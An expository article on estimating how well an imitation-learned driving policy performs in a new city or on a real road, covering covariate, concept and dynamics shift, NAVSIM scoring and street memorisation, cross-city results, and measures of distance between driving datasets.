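# Estimating confidence in a learned driving policy moved to a new environment

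## What is being decided when a driving policy moves to a new place

A learned driving policy is a function, fitted to data, that turns sensor input and the vehicle's own state into a planned path or a control command. The sensor input may come from cameras, radar or lidar (ranging by laser), and many policies also receive a route and a map. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes steering and throttle values, trajectories and probability distributions over trajectories among the outputs. Engineers mostly fit these policies by imitation, recording people driving and adjusting the policy until its output resembles what those people did, so the result depends on where they drove. Anyone moving the policy to another city or climate, or from a simulator to a real road, first needs an estimate of how well it will drive there and some idea of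 how far to trust that estimate.

A company with a driving policy trained on recordings from Boston might have to decide whether to use it in Singapore. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair in its main experiments because the two cities differ in driving side, road geometry and traffic rules. Boston is the source domain, which is the place, conditions or simulator that the training data came from. Singapore is the target domain, which is the new place, conditions or real road where the policy is meant to drive. Robotaxi operators face the same choice whenever they expand, as Waymo plans to do in Singapore, according to CNA's *Alphabet's Waymo to launch driverless ride-hailing service in Singapore by 2028*.

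A domain is usually narrower than a city. Wang and colleagues took their data from nuPlan, a public collection of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) explains that nuPlan leaves out heavy rain and night because both would have degraded the perception system that labels the recordings. The source domain of a policy trained on the Boston data is therefore Boston by day, and Boston at night is a new domain.

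The company also has to specify the operational design domain (ODD) for Singapore, which is the set of roads, weather, times and traffic in which it intends the vehicle to operate. The ODD might be main roads in the western districts, by day and night, in anything short of a monsoon downpour. The release decision is the decision to let the policy drive in the target domain without a human ready to take over. It applies to one version of the policy and one ODD. If the company removes night driving from the ODD, it also removes one difference from Boston. If it retrains the policy on Singapore data, the result is a new policy, and the old policy's test results provide little evidence about whether to release it.

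A situation can be inside the ODD but missing from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have appeared in too few training images for the detector to learn it. The detector may also have failed to learn a sign for which it had enough images, because of how the training went. Adding Singapore to the ODD widens the area where the policy has to be safe without changing what the policy has learned.

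### Testing with and without consequences

An open-loop test compares the policy's plans with recorded driving, so the plans don't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives in simulation or on the road, and its actions affect the situations it faces next.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give very different results for the same policy. Suppose every one-second plan ends 10 centimetres too far to the left. In the open-loop test, each new plan starts from the human driver's recorded position, so the error stays at 10 centimetres and the policy looks accurate. In the closed-loop test, each plan starts where the last one ended. If the policy never corrects the drift, after 15 seconds the car is 1.5 metres too far to the left and probably in another lane. Competent human drivers rarely produce the camera view from that position, so the training data contain few examples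 of how to get back. Guan and colleagues describe the general difference in terms of distributions. An open-loop test scores the policy in the states the expert visited, whereas a closed-loop test scores it in the states the policy itself brings about.

Open-loop tests can also be too harsh. If the human driver waited behind a parked van and the policy plans to pass it safely, the difference counts as an error. These tests remain popular because they take few resources to run and anyone can repeat them exactly.

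### Three ways in which the target can differ

Covariate shift means that the policy's inputs x change in frequency or appearance while the right action y for a given input stays the same, so p(x) changes and p(y | x) does not. Singapore has different vegetation, different buses and more wet asphalt than the Boston recordings show, but in both cities the car should brake when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. *Is it Safe to Drive?* (Guo, Kurup and Shah, 2018) lists many things that can vary in this way, including light, lane markings, road damage, construction sites and traffic density.

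Writers on imitation learning use "covariate shift" slightly differently. In Karnchanachari and colleagues' paper, it means the drift out of the training data that a policy's own accumulating errors cause, as in the 15-second example. Both usages concern changed inputs, but a new city changes them before the policy has done anything, while the drift appears only in closed loop. A policy in Singapore will be subject to both at once.

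Under concept shift, p(y | x) differs between the domains, so the right action for the same input changes. On an empty two-way street without markings, the same camera image calls for keeping right in Boston and left in Singapore. Local custom can also cause concept shift. Karnchanachari and colleagues list a customary order of precedence for left turns in Pittsburgh among the peculiarities of nuPlan's cities. A policy from Boston could therefore misjudge a junction in Pittsburgh, even though traffic keeps to the same side of the road and most of the traffic law is the same.

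Whether a difference counts as concept shift depends on what the policy receives as input. If the input includes a map with the direction of each lane, "follow the lane that runs your way" is correct in both Boston and Singapore, and switching sides of the road changes only the inputs. *TerraZero* (2026), which describes a simulator where policies learn by driving among copies of themselves, similarly distinguishes memorising a side from following the local lane layout. Two teams could therefore classify the move from Boston to Singapore differently and both be right about their own policy.

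The definition also has a weakness where the inputs do not overlap. If a road sign exists only in Singapore, nobody can say what the right response to it would be in Boston, so there is no pair of responses to compare. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that this mismatch leaves the usual measure of concept shift ill-defined and proposes a replacement. A driving team can therefore separate the two kinds of shift cleanly only for situations that occur in both places.

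Dynamics shift means that the same action has different consequences because of differences in road grip, the vehicle or other road users. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it formally as a case where source and target share their states, actions and rewards but differ in P(s′ | s, a), the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. For example, a car braking from speed v needs roughly v²/(2μg) to stop, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. At 50 km/h, the same brake command stops the car in about 14 metres for μ = 0.7, a plausible value for dry asphalt, and about 25 metres for μ = 0.4 on a wet road. Other drivers are also part of the dynamics, since edging forward at a merge may open a gap in one city and make other drivers honk in another. Terminology varies,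 and Hodge and colleagues classify a change in tyre friction as "semantic shift".

An analyst can detect covariate shift from the inputs alone. Detecting concept shift also requires knowing the right actions, and dynamics shift can be detected only if someone acts in the new place and records what happens.

### Four quantities that share the name "confidence"

An engineer who reports high confidence in the policy for Singapore may have any of four quantities in mind.

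Confidence can refer to the model's own uncertainty about a single plan. A policy that outputs a probability distribution may put 98 per cent on one trajectory. This figure measures how concentrated the output is, and training on Boston data does not ensure that it matches how often such plans are right in Singapore. Confidence can also be based on the out-of-distribution (OOD) score, which measures how unlike the training data a single input or short sequence is, so a lower score means higher confidence.

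The predicted target score estimates how well the policy will perform across the whole target domain instead of at one moment. The estimate is made before the policy drives there and might be, for instance, the share of routes it will complete without leaving the road or hitting anything.

The last is the justified degree of belief in a safety claim. Safety engineers set out the grounds for such a claim in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment (definition quoted in *Safe AI*, 2022). The claim is either true or false, but *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which covers a different class of AI system, proposes expressing the degree of belief in it as a probability. How much belief is enough depends on the claim and the decision at stake, as *Assurance 2.0* (2020) argues.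 Such a probability deserves some suspicion, since *Safe AI* warns that the usual methods for calculating it can give implausible results.

These quantities can easily conflict. Suppose a camera-only policy trained in Boston is turning out of an empty side street in Singapore on a dry afternoon. The image resembles thousands of Boston images, so the OOD score is low. The policy puts 98 per cent of its probability on turning into the right-hand half of the road, where it will meet oncoming traffic because traffic in Singapore keeps left. A sound predicted target score would be very low.

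A policy can also act safely when its certainty is low or the input's OOD score is high. Behind a stopped delivery van, a policy may split its probability evenly between waiting and passing because both are safe, so its certainty is low even though the input is familiar. A carnival float across the road may produce a very high OOD score while the policy correctly puts nearly all its probability on stopping.

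The predicted target score and the belief in safety can differ just as widely. Suppose the policy completes all 200 of its simulated routes, 1,000 kilometres in total, and its predicted target score is close to 100 per cent. Suppose also that the release decision rests on the claim that the policy causes fewer than one injury crash in ten million kilometres. A policy exactly at that limit would have, on average, 0.0001 injury crashes in 1,000 kilometres, and a policy a hundred times worse would have 0.01. Both would almost always complete the routes without an injury crash, so even if the simulator were perfect, the result should barely change anyone's belief in the claim. A shuttle that drives slowly along one quiet lane and stops whenever its confidence is low may score badly on a measure that treats late arrival as failure, even though everyone involved has good reason to believe that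 it will not seriously hurt anybody.

### What evidence about the target can answer

A company deciding whether to move its driving policy to Singapore may have evidence ranging from a map to months of supervised driving. The evidence below is ordered by how much of the driving problem it includes, from least to most.

Wang and colleagues point out that lane-level maps, speed limits and traffic density figures are cheaper to obtain than driving records. An analyst can use them to check which roads and rules in Singapore have no counterpart in the Boston data, including the side of traffic, junction layouts and lane widths, and then guess where the right action will differ. This information doesn't show what the cameras will see or how people there drive. Maps also have gaps, and Wang and colleagues name kerbside parking and unmapped access areas as examples.

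**Unlabelled sensor logs** are camera or lidar recordings from the target environment with no record of the right action. An analyst can use them to estimate how much the inputs differ from the training data, either by computing an OOD score for each input or by computing a domain distance, which measures how different two collections of driving data are. The analyst can also run the policy on the recordings and watch whether its plans become erratic, but still can't tell whether the plans are right, because concept shift may not be visible in the inputs. For example, streets that differ only in which side traffic drives on can look almost identical.

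**Logs of human driving.** Recordings that include what a local driver did allow an open-loop test of whether the policy plans what local people do. In this test, concept shift shows up as disagreement between the policy and the drivers that recurs in the same kind of situation. The nuPlan team had its operators drive manually and in a natural style, because a log of partly automated driving also contains the automation's behavior. The operators followed known routes, such as those between hotels and casinos in Las Vegas, so their logs represent those routes better than the city as a whole. The logs also contain few recoveries from bad positions, since good drivers seldom get into them.

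**A simulator of the place** lets the policy act on its own plans, so the company can measure whether errors accumulate and how often the car leaves the road or hits something. These measurements are only as good as the simulated road users and physics. In nuPlan's simulator, other vehicles can react using the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for following the car in front, but pedestrians and cyclists only repeat their recorded movements, so a simulated pedestrian will walk into a car that a real one would have avoided. Wang and colleagues build their simulator from the map and basic traffic figures and move each vehicle by exact steps in position and heading. They leave out perception and low-level vehicle dynamics, so their simulator can't reveal a loss of grip in the rain. A simulator made from a map alone shows the consequences of the policy's actions on that map, but adds hardly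 any facts about Singapore. A simulator ranks above logs of human driving only if its builders have used such logs, or something equally informative, to make the traffic behave like local traffic.

**Trial drives** take place in the target domain before driverless operation, with a human ready to take over. Real sensors, local drivers and wet asphalt are all present at once, so all three kinds of shift can affect the result. The company can record how often the human has to intervene, and in which situations. However, trial drives cover few kilometres relative to how rarely serious crashes happen, and each intervention cuts the episode short, so someone still has to judge what the policy would have done next.

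## Measuring how much performance falls in new places

Any estimate of how a policy will perform in a new place starts from its score in the source domain, which teams usually measure on recordings kept out of training. This score can be too high if the training cars drove the same streets on other days, because a policy can memorize a street and plan well there without using its cameras to detect the road layout. A policy trained in Boston would lose this advantage in Singapore, and also on any Boston street that no training car had visited.

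### The PDM score

Most of the measurements below come from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from the more challenging nuPlan recordings, and use its Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS). Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, describe how version 1 works. The benchmark gives the policy the sensor data from one moment, and the policy returns a trajectory for the next four seconds. A simulator moves the car along that trajectory while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, give the formula as

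PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC (no at-fault collision) falls to 0 if the car is to blame for hitting another road user, and DAC (drivable area compliance) falls to 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. EP measures progress along the route, TTC (time to collision) checks that the car never comes close to hitting something at its current speed, and C checks that the ride is comfortable. Papers usually multiply the result by 100. A safe, comfortable plan with EP = 0.8 scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 91.7 points. The same plan would score 50 if it failed the TTC check and 0 if it left the drivable area.

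NAVSIM version 2 uses an extended score (EPDMS), with added penalties for driving in the wrong direction and ignoring traffic lights, and new terms for lane keeping and more aspects of comfort. It also adds a second stage, in which the policy plans again from synthetic camera views at positions the car might have reached.

The PDMS falls between an open-loop and a closed-loop test, though Naeinian and colleagues call it closed-loop evaluation. The simulator carries out the policy's plan, so a plan that differs from the human driver's can still score well. But the policy never has to plan again from the position it has reached, so a slow drift to the left would go unnoticed, and a high PDMS is only weak evidence about longer drives.

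Löwens and colleagues also found that a policy can earn a high PDMS without seeing the traffic. They replaced the camera images used by the planner DrivoR with stored image features from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot. These features capture the road layout and give some indication of how busy the place usually is, but they don't include the cars and pedestrians present at that moment. DrivoR scored 93.7 with its cameras, 91.1 with the stored features, and 72.9 with only its own speed, acceleration and route command. The car's initial speed and acceleration often show that the human driver was already braking, and cautious driving is usually enough to avoid problems for four seconds.

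The same substitution worked much less well in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA driving simulator, where every route begins with the car standing still. The policy succeeded on 9.5 per cent of routes with the stored features and 30.5 per cent with cameras. A high PDMS therefore depends heavily on information about the road, which a policy may already have learned in training.

### How much of the score is memory of the test streets

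Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) report in *Don't Test Where You Trained* that 89.6 per cent of the test scenes in NAVSIM version 1 lie within 4 metres of a training scene. To remove the overlap, they divided each of the four cities into regions and assigned each region to training, validation or testing. In this geographic split, only 0.2 per cent of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene, all at the borders between regions.

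Comparing each policy's score on its own test set would have hidden most of the effect. Latent TransFuser, a camera-only planner, loses 0.3 points in that comparison, and a baseline without sensors gains 2.3. Poh and colleagues attribute this to the different mix of scenes in the two splits. Las Vegas, for example, supplies 33.5 per cent of the original test scenes and 55.6 per cent of the new ones.

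They therefore also compared both versions of each policy on the same 7,941 scenes, none of which were in either version's training data. The version trained on the original split may have been trained on another drive through the same place, while the version trained on the geographic split was not. They counted a place as visited if a scene in the original training data was within 5 metres and faced the same way to within 15 degrees. This was true of 6,769 scenes.

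| Policy | Input | PDMS, original split | PDMS, geographic split | Loss | Loss at visited places | Loss at other places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | cameras, lidar | 87.45 | 81.39 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| Latent TransFuser | cameras | 81.02 | 77.19 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | cameras | 93.16 | 89.72 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP | own motion only | 64.34 | 62.82 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

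Ego-MLP receives only the car's own state and past path, so it can't recognise a place. Its loss of 1.5 points roughly indicates how much the change of training data lowers the score apart from any memory of locations. The three policies with sensors lose 3.4 to 6.1 points, nearly all of it where a training car had driven before. Elsewhere, the policies trained on the original split did no better than those trained on the geographic split. Latent TransFuser did better there with the geographic split, but about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore account for almost all of that difference.

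The extra loss at visited places also appears within each of Singapore, Boston and Pittsburgh, which suggests that differences between cities don't fully explain it. Visited and unvisited places might still differ in other ways. For DrivoR in Boston, the extra loss is too small to distinguish from zero. Las Vegas has only 41 unvisited scenes, too few to tell whether the extra loss appears there.

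The maps that two of the policies draw as a by-product are more direct evidence of memory. About 65 per cent of the mapped area is outside the camera images or hidden behind something. With the original split, DiffusionDrive predicted hidden road almost as accurately as visible road. The overlap between predicted and true area was 0.65 for hidden road and 0.66 for visible road. With the geographic split, the overlap was 0.48 for hidden road and 0.54 for visible road. Both policies plan from a single moment of sensor data, so they can't have seen the hidden parts a few seconds earlier. Training them without the map task did not remove the gap in PDMS, so policies memorise places even when they aren't trained to draw maps.

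### Two results for Pittsburgh

Löwens and colleagues had considered the same explanation and thought it unlikely. They removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data and tested the policy only on Pittsburgh scenes from the two-stage test in NAVSIM version 2. Its score rose from 39.0 to 42.7 EPDMS, whereas it should have fallen if DrivoR had relied on remembered streets. A similar test in Bench2Drive, with two simulated towns left out of training, also showed no drop.

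Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh experiment with DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser on the recorded scenes of version 1. When Pittsburgh was left out of training, the two policies lost 10.8 and 10.6 points there and less than one point in the other cities. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so most of the other two policies' loss there depends on their sensor input.

The experiments differ in the policy, the score, the behaviour of surrounding traffic and the test scenes. They may also differ in how much training data the teams removed, since one team reports about 20 per cent and the other 9 per cent. The policy probably doesn't explain the contradiction, because DrivoR lost 9.1 points at visited places in Pittsburgh when Poh and colleagues compared the two splits.

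The change in scoring method doesn't explain it either. On the recorded first-stage scenes of the version 2 test, DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser lost even more without Pittsburgh (19.4 and 15.9 EPDMS points). The remaining possible causes are the second stage, with its synthetic views away from the recorded path, and the reactive traffic. Remembering the usual path along a street may help less when the car starts off that path, but nobody has tested this by scoring one policy with and without Pittsburgh on both recorded and synthetic scenes. Until someone does, a source score from recorded scenes on familiar streets is best treated as several points too high.

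### Training in one city and testing in another

Naeinian and colleagues measured how much a planner's performance falls when it is moved between Boston and Singapore. They used nuScenes, a dataset of about a thousand scenes recorded in the two cities, and an open-loop test that measures the average distance between the planned and recorded positions over three seconds. A planner with a conventional image encoder, trained in Boston, had an error of 0.60 metres in Boston and 5.86 metres in Singapore, which is 9.8 times as large. The share of its plans that led to a collision rose from 0.32 to 6.19 per cent. A planner trained in Singapore had an error of 0.87 metres there and 1.11 metres in Boston, which is only 1.28 times as large.

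These ratios compare errors on different scenes, so they combine the effect of moving the policy with any difference in difficulty between the cities. Comparing planners on the same target scenes separates these effects. In Singapore, the Boston planner's error was 6.7 times that of the planner trained there (5.86 against 0.87 metres). In Boston, the Singapore planner's error was 1.85 times the local planner's (1.11 against 0.60 metres). By this measure, moving from Boston to Singapore still increases error much more than the reverse move, but the ratio for the reverse move rises from 1.28 to 1.85.

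A ratio near 1 can also mean that the policy was already poor before it was moved. One planner with a DINOv2 image encoder had a Singapore-to-Boston ratio of 1.03, but its error was already 3.69 metres in its training city and rose to 3.80 metres in the new one.

Naeinian and colleagues report that an encoder trained on unlabelled driving images reduced the Boston-to-Singapore ratio to 1.20. There are two reasons to treat this figure with caution. The images came from nuScenes, which covers both cities, and the team doesn't report leaving Singapore out. The paper also gives two different home errors for the planner with this encoder, 0.79 metres in the main results and 1.38 metres in the supplement, although the two sets of results agree for the planner with the conventional encoder.

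The experiments on NAVSIM cover all four nuPlan cities. The table gives the PDMS of TransFuser with a conventional encoder. TransFuser is a planner that uses cameras and lidar.

| Training data | Las Vegas | Boston | Pittsburgh | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 89.2 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 45.3 |
| Boston | 75.3 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 41.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 68.8 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 43.0 |
| Singapore | 57.9 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 41.0 |
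| All four cities | 88.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 59.9 |

The Boston policy falls from 73.3 points at home to 41.5 in Singapore. Unfamiliar streets and left-hand traffic probably don't explain the whole drop, because the policy trained in Singapore does no better there, scoring 41.0. Pittsburgh's own policy has no advantage at home either. The amount of training data is probably part of the explanation, since the Las Vegas set contains about 73 hours of driving and the Singapore set about 6.

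The policy trained on all four cities is a more useful baseline. The Boston policy scored 18.4 points below it in Singapore, but only 8.1 points below it in Boston. Small differences in the table mean little, because each result comes from a single training run and the local policy did have a clear advantage with some other encoders. The tests also used NAVSIM's ordinary test scenes, where policies could have scored higher in their home cities by remembering locations from training.

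*TerraZero* reports almost no drop in performance when policies move between cities. Wu and colleagues trained separate policies on five sources, including Las Vegas alone, the American nuPlan cities, and five synthetic towns from CARLA. They tested each policy on the four nuPlan cities and a Waymo dataset, scoring safety as the worst of four EPDMS components. Averaged over the targets, the five policies scored between 0.722 and 0.740. All five scored around 0.54 in Las Vegas, including the one trained only there, while scores in the other nuPlan cities were 0.82 to 0.83. Singapore was among the best targets even though four of the five training sources contained only right-hand traffic.

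The policies in *TerraZero* receive the lane layout and the positions of other road users as data instead of finding them in camera images. This removes much of what the planners in the other studies had to recognise in Singapore, including which side to drive on. In the safety test, the surrounding traffic repeated its recorded movements, so it could not react to the policy as local drivers would. With about 100 scenarios for each pair of source and target, a home advantage of a few points could also go undetected. The result supports moving a planner to a new city if its map and perception are already correct there, but it provides little evidence about a policy that drives from cameras.

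### Moving from a simulator to a van

When a policy leaves its simulator, its inputs and outputs change along with its location. In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied three policies trained in the CARLA simulator by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward). Each policy originally received a perfect, labelled overhead view of its surroundings and sent commands directly to the simulated car. The team first trained the policies to output a path curvature and a target speed, which a conventional controller can carry out on different vehicles. They then replaced the perfect view with one reconstructed from a single front camera and continued the training.

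The team measured how much these changes reduced performance on ten routes in CARLA. After both changes, the policies succeeded on 20 to 27 per cent of routes and covered 44 to 69 per cent of their former distance. The team trained each policy once and tested it three times. If every test covered all ten routes, 27 per cent means 8 successes in 30 drives, and the usual 95 per cent confidence interval is about 14 to 44 per cent. The drop is large, but these results aren't enough to rank the three policies reliably by success rate.

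The training records also show that the choice of denominator can reverse a result. For one policy, collisions per episode fell from 0.85 to 0.33 after both changes, but collisions per kilometre rose from 11.3 to 25.7. The average distance per episode also fell, from 320 to 72 metres.

Huang and colleagues then tested a policy on a full-size Ford van in Madison, Wisconsin, without training it on any real driving. The van followed other cars, avoided obstacles and dealt with stop signs. A separate safety layer limited sudden steering and could brake in an emergency. In initial testing, it also held the speed to 15 km/h, at which a vehicle on dry asphalt can stop in under two metres. The team presents the trial as a proof of concept. It shows that the policy can operate the van in simple situations, but gives little evidence of how often the policy would fail in ordinary traffic.

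### A procedure for measuring the drop

A company with recordings from several places can measure the drop before it drives in the target domain. It should hold out whole regions from every stage of training, including that of the image encoder. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 56 metres in a four-second plan, so it is sensible to keep training and test regions at least that far apart. Testing on held-out districts of Boston would give a source score less affected by overlap with the training data, and holding out Pittsburgh would show how much performance falls in a new city. Neither test covers the change to left-hand traffic in Singapore.

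The company should then compare a policy trained with data from the held-out region to one trained without it, using the same scenes for both. If aᵢ and bᵢ are their respective scores on scene i, the drop is the average of aᵢ − bᵢ over all n scenes. Training a baseline without sensor input on each of the same two datasets helps show how much of the drop comes from the change in training data alone.

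Scenes from the same drive aren't independent, because they share a street, a time of day and often the same vehicle in front. The Pittsburgh test above had roughly 2,400 scenes but only 22 drives. If the correlation between scenes in a drive were 0.1, they would carry about as much information as 200 independent scenes. Poh and colleagues therefore resample whole drives. They draw drives at random with replacement, recompute the drop with all the scenes from those drives, and repeat this 2,000 times. The interval covers the middle 95 per cent of the results. DiffusionDrive lost 10.8 points in Pittsburgh, with an interval from 7.7 to 15.0.

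Resampling doesn't capture the variation between training runs, so the company should also train each version more than once. Latent TransFuser's performance drop in Pittsburgh ranged from 5.4 to 14.8 points, depending on which training runs Poh and colleagues compared.

Results should report complete failures separately, because the mean would look much the same if every plan had become slightly slower, which would matter far less for safety. If z is the share of scenes with a PDMS of 0 and m is the average of the rest, the overall mean is (1 − z)·m. In the same-scene comparison, DiffusionDrive's z rose from 5.4 to 10.6 per cent with the geographic split, while m fell only from 92.5 to 91.1. The additional failures alone account for about 4.8 of the 6.1 points lost.

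The company should also record why a scene scored 0. On one narrow street in Pittsburgh, two policies trained on the geographic split planned paths a few decimetres too far to the left and went outside the drivable area, so their score fell from 98 to 0. On a road in Las Vegas, DiffusionDrive also scored 0, but for driving into the vehicle in front.

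## Measuring how different two driving domains are

A company that knows how much worse its policy trained in Boston performs in Pittsburgh still has to judge whether Singapore differs more from Boston than Pittsburgh does. A domain distance measures that difference. Whether a larger distance means worse driving depends partly on what the analyst chose to compare.

### What to compare

Comparisons of driving domains usually start with images, because they need only unlabelled recordings. An image distance between Boston and Singapore will include differences in how trees and buses look, most of which don't change what the car should do, but it may barely reflect the switch from right-hand to left-hand traffic.

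**Road layouts** require only maps, but comparing them leaves out weather, traffic and appearance.

**Other road users' behaviour** includes speeds, following distances and cut-ins, where a vehicle moves into the lane just ahead. Comparing behaviour leaves out differences in appearance, and the result depends on how well the recordings represent local traffic. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) compares car-following in Waymo's public dataset with everyday driving recorded separately in Phoenix, and concludes that the dataset does not capture the full variety of behaviour. The study tests 29,450 Phoenix–Waymo pairs against 299,925 Waymo–Waymo pairs, but these come from only 38 Phoenix episodes and 775 Waymo episodes, so shuffling the pairs as if they were independent overstates the certainty. A distance between two datasets can also reflect how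 each team chose its recordings, as well as how the places differ.

**Vehicle dynamics** require records of commands and the resulting motion. A comparison of dynamics alone leaves out anything the policy has to recognise.

Comparing **the relation between input and correct action** is the only one of these methods that detects concept shift directly. It usually uses local drivers' actions as the correct ones, and it provides little information about situations that occur in only one of the two datasets.

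### Four distances on one example

Image comparisons usually start with an encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of d numbers called features. Each dataset then becomes a set of points in d dimensions, and comparing the datasets means comparing these sets. The example below uses a single feature that is normally distributed in both cities, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in Boston, and mean 1 and standard deviation 2 in Singapore.

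**Fréchet distance.** The analyst runs the encoder over both datasets, computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of each set of features, and inserts them into the formula that Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) give in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*:

D² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁) + Tr(Σ₂) − 2 Tr((Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². The example gives 1 + 1 = 2. Papers usually report this squared value and call it the Fréchet distance.

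The formula uses only means and covariances. If half the images from a third city had a feature value of −1 and half had +1, their mean and standard deviation would equal Boston's, and the Fréchet distance from Boston would be 0. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) therefore treats the common version for images as a quick-to-compute approximation that assumes normal distributions, rather than an exact distance between two sets of images.

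**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).** This measure compares the average similarity of points within each dataset with the average similarity between the datasets. The similarity of two points is often k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2s²), where the analyst chooses the width s. *A Style-Based Profiling Framework for Quantifying the Synthetic-to-Real Gap* (2025), which compares synthetic and real driving datasets, estimates the squared discrepancy as

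MMD² = average k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + average k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2 × average k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The averages within a dataset leave out each point's similarity to itself. In the example with s = 1, the average similarity is 0.577 within Boston, 0.333 within Singapore and 0.376 between them, so MMD² is about 0.16. With s = 10, MMD² falls to 0.01, and nearly all of that comes from the difference in means. Two MMD values are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same features and width.

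**Domain-classifier distance.** The analyst takes equal numbers of points from both datasets, trains a classifier on some of them to tell which dataset a point came from, and measures its error ε on the rest. The proxy A-distance is

A = 2(1 − 2ε)

A classifier that guesses gives a distance of 0, and one that separates the domains perfectly gives 2. In the example, the best rule assigns values between −1.85 and 1.18 to Boston and all others to Singapore. It is right 69.5 per cent of the time, which gives A = 0.78. A classifier with a single cut-off is right at most 67.3 per cent of the time, which gives 0.69. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of values. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* that it equals 2 × (best accuracy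 − ½), which is half of A for the best classifier. Apart from sampling error, any weaker classifier gives too low a figure.

The same team applied the method to real road tests of one fixed version of a driving system. Their encoder uses road structure and the motion of the car and surrounding road users, not images. A classifier distinguished two weeks in the same region with 53.3 per cent accuracy, and two regions in the same week with 66.5 per cent. By the formula above, the proxy A-distances are about 0.13 and 0.66, so the data differed much more between regions than between weeks.

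A classifier using camera images might separate any two cities perfectly by street furniture or even camera settings. Pittsburgh and Singapore would then both be at the maximum distance of 2 from Boston, and the measure would be no use for ranking them. A p-value doesn't solve this problem. In a test by Lu and colleagues on synthetic data, a small local shift and a large general one both had p = 0.012, although the classifier's accuracy was 53.1 per cent for the first and 64.9 per cent for the second.

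**Optimal transport.** Here the distance is the lowest cost of turning one cloud of points into the other. The analyst chooses a cost c(xᵢ, yⱼ) for moving a unit of weight from point i to point j, and a program finds the amounts πᵢⱼ that minimise

Σ πᵢⱼ c(xᵢ, yⱼ)

while using up the weight of every source point and filling every target point. If the cost is squared distance, the cheapest plan in the example moves each Boston value x to 1 + 2x. The move has length 1 + x, and the average of (1 + x)² is 2. This equals the squared Fréchet distance, as it always does for normal distributions. It can differ for others. The third city, with values of −1 and +1, is at an optimal-transport distance of about 0.40 from Boston, where the Fréchet distance is 0.

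The transport cost can include geographic distance as well as features. *OT on the Map* (2026) combines the difference between images with the distance between the camera locations. A driving team would have to justify including geographic distance, because a city closer to Boston doesn't necessarily have roads or driving customs more like Boston's.

### Adding the correct action

None of these four distances changes if the images stay the same and the right action is reversed. Optimal transport can include labels, and the best-known version is the Optimal Transport Dataset Distance (OTDD), which Alvarez-Melis and Fusi introduced in 2020. It uses the cost

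‖x − x′‖² + W²(αᵧ, αᵧ′)

where αᵧ is the collection of all inputs with label y, and W² is the ordinary squared transport distance between two such collections. OTDD therefore compares labels through the inputs that carry them, which allows it to compare datasets with entirely different sets of labels.

OTDD compares labels only through the inputs that carry them, which is a serious weakness for driving. Suppose the Boston and Singapore datasets contain identical pictures of empty streets, labelled "keep right" in Boston and "keep left" in Singapore. The two labels have the same inputs, so OTDD is 0. An analyst can avoid this by comparing the actions themselves, with a cost such as ‖x − x′‖² + λ‖a − a′‖², where a is the path driven and λ sets how much a difference in path counts. If the pictures are all identical and the paths are 3 metres apart, the distance is 9λ.

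The Cross-Learning Score (CLS) measures the relation between input and response more directly. Sun and Zhang (2025) define it in *Quantifying Dataset Similarity to Guide Transfer Learning* as

CLS = ½ (error of the target model on source data + error of the source model on target data)

The analyst trains one model on each dataset and tests each model on the other dataset. The score is the average of the two errors. If the error is the share of wrong answers, the empty streets would get the maximum score of 1, because each model would always choose the wrong side. Sun and Zhang show that for a simple two-class problem with little noise, the score is approximately θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two models' decision boundaries. In one of their simulations, the score changed steadily with this angle, while OTDD and two distances between input distributions did not.

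The average can hide a large difference between the two directions. Naeinian and colleagues reported nuScenes errors of 5.86 metres from Boston to Singapore and 1.11 metres the other way, which give a cross-learning score of 3.49 metres for both moves. Sun and Zhang allow unequal weights, so a company moving a policy only from Boston to Singapore could put all the weight on the 5.86-metre error. The score would then be the result of an open-loop test of the Boston policy in Singapore, and the company would no longer need a separate measure of distance.

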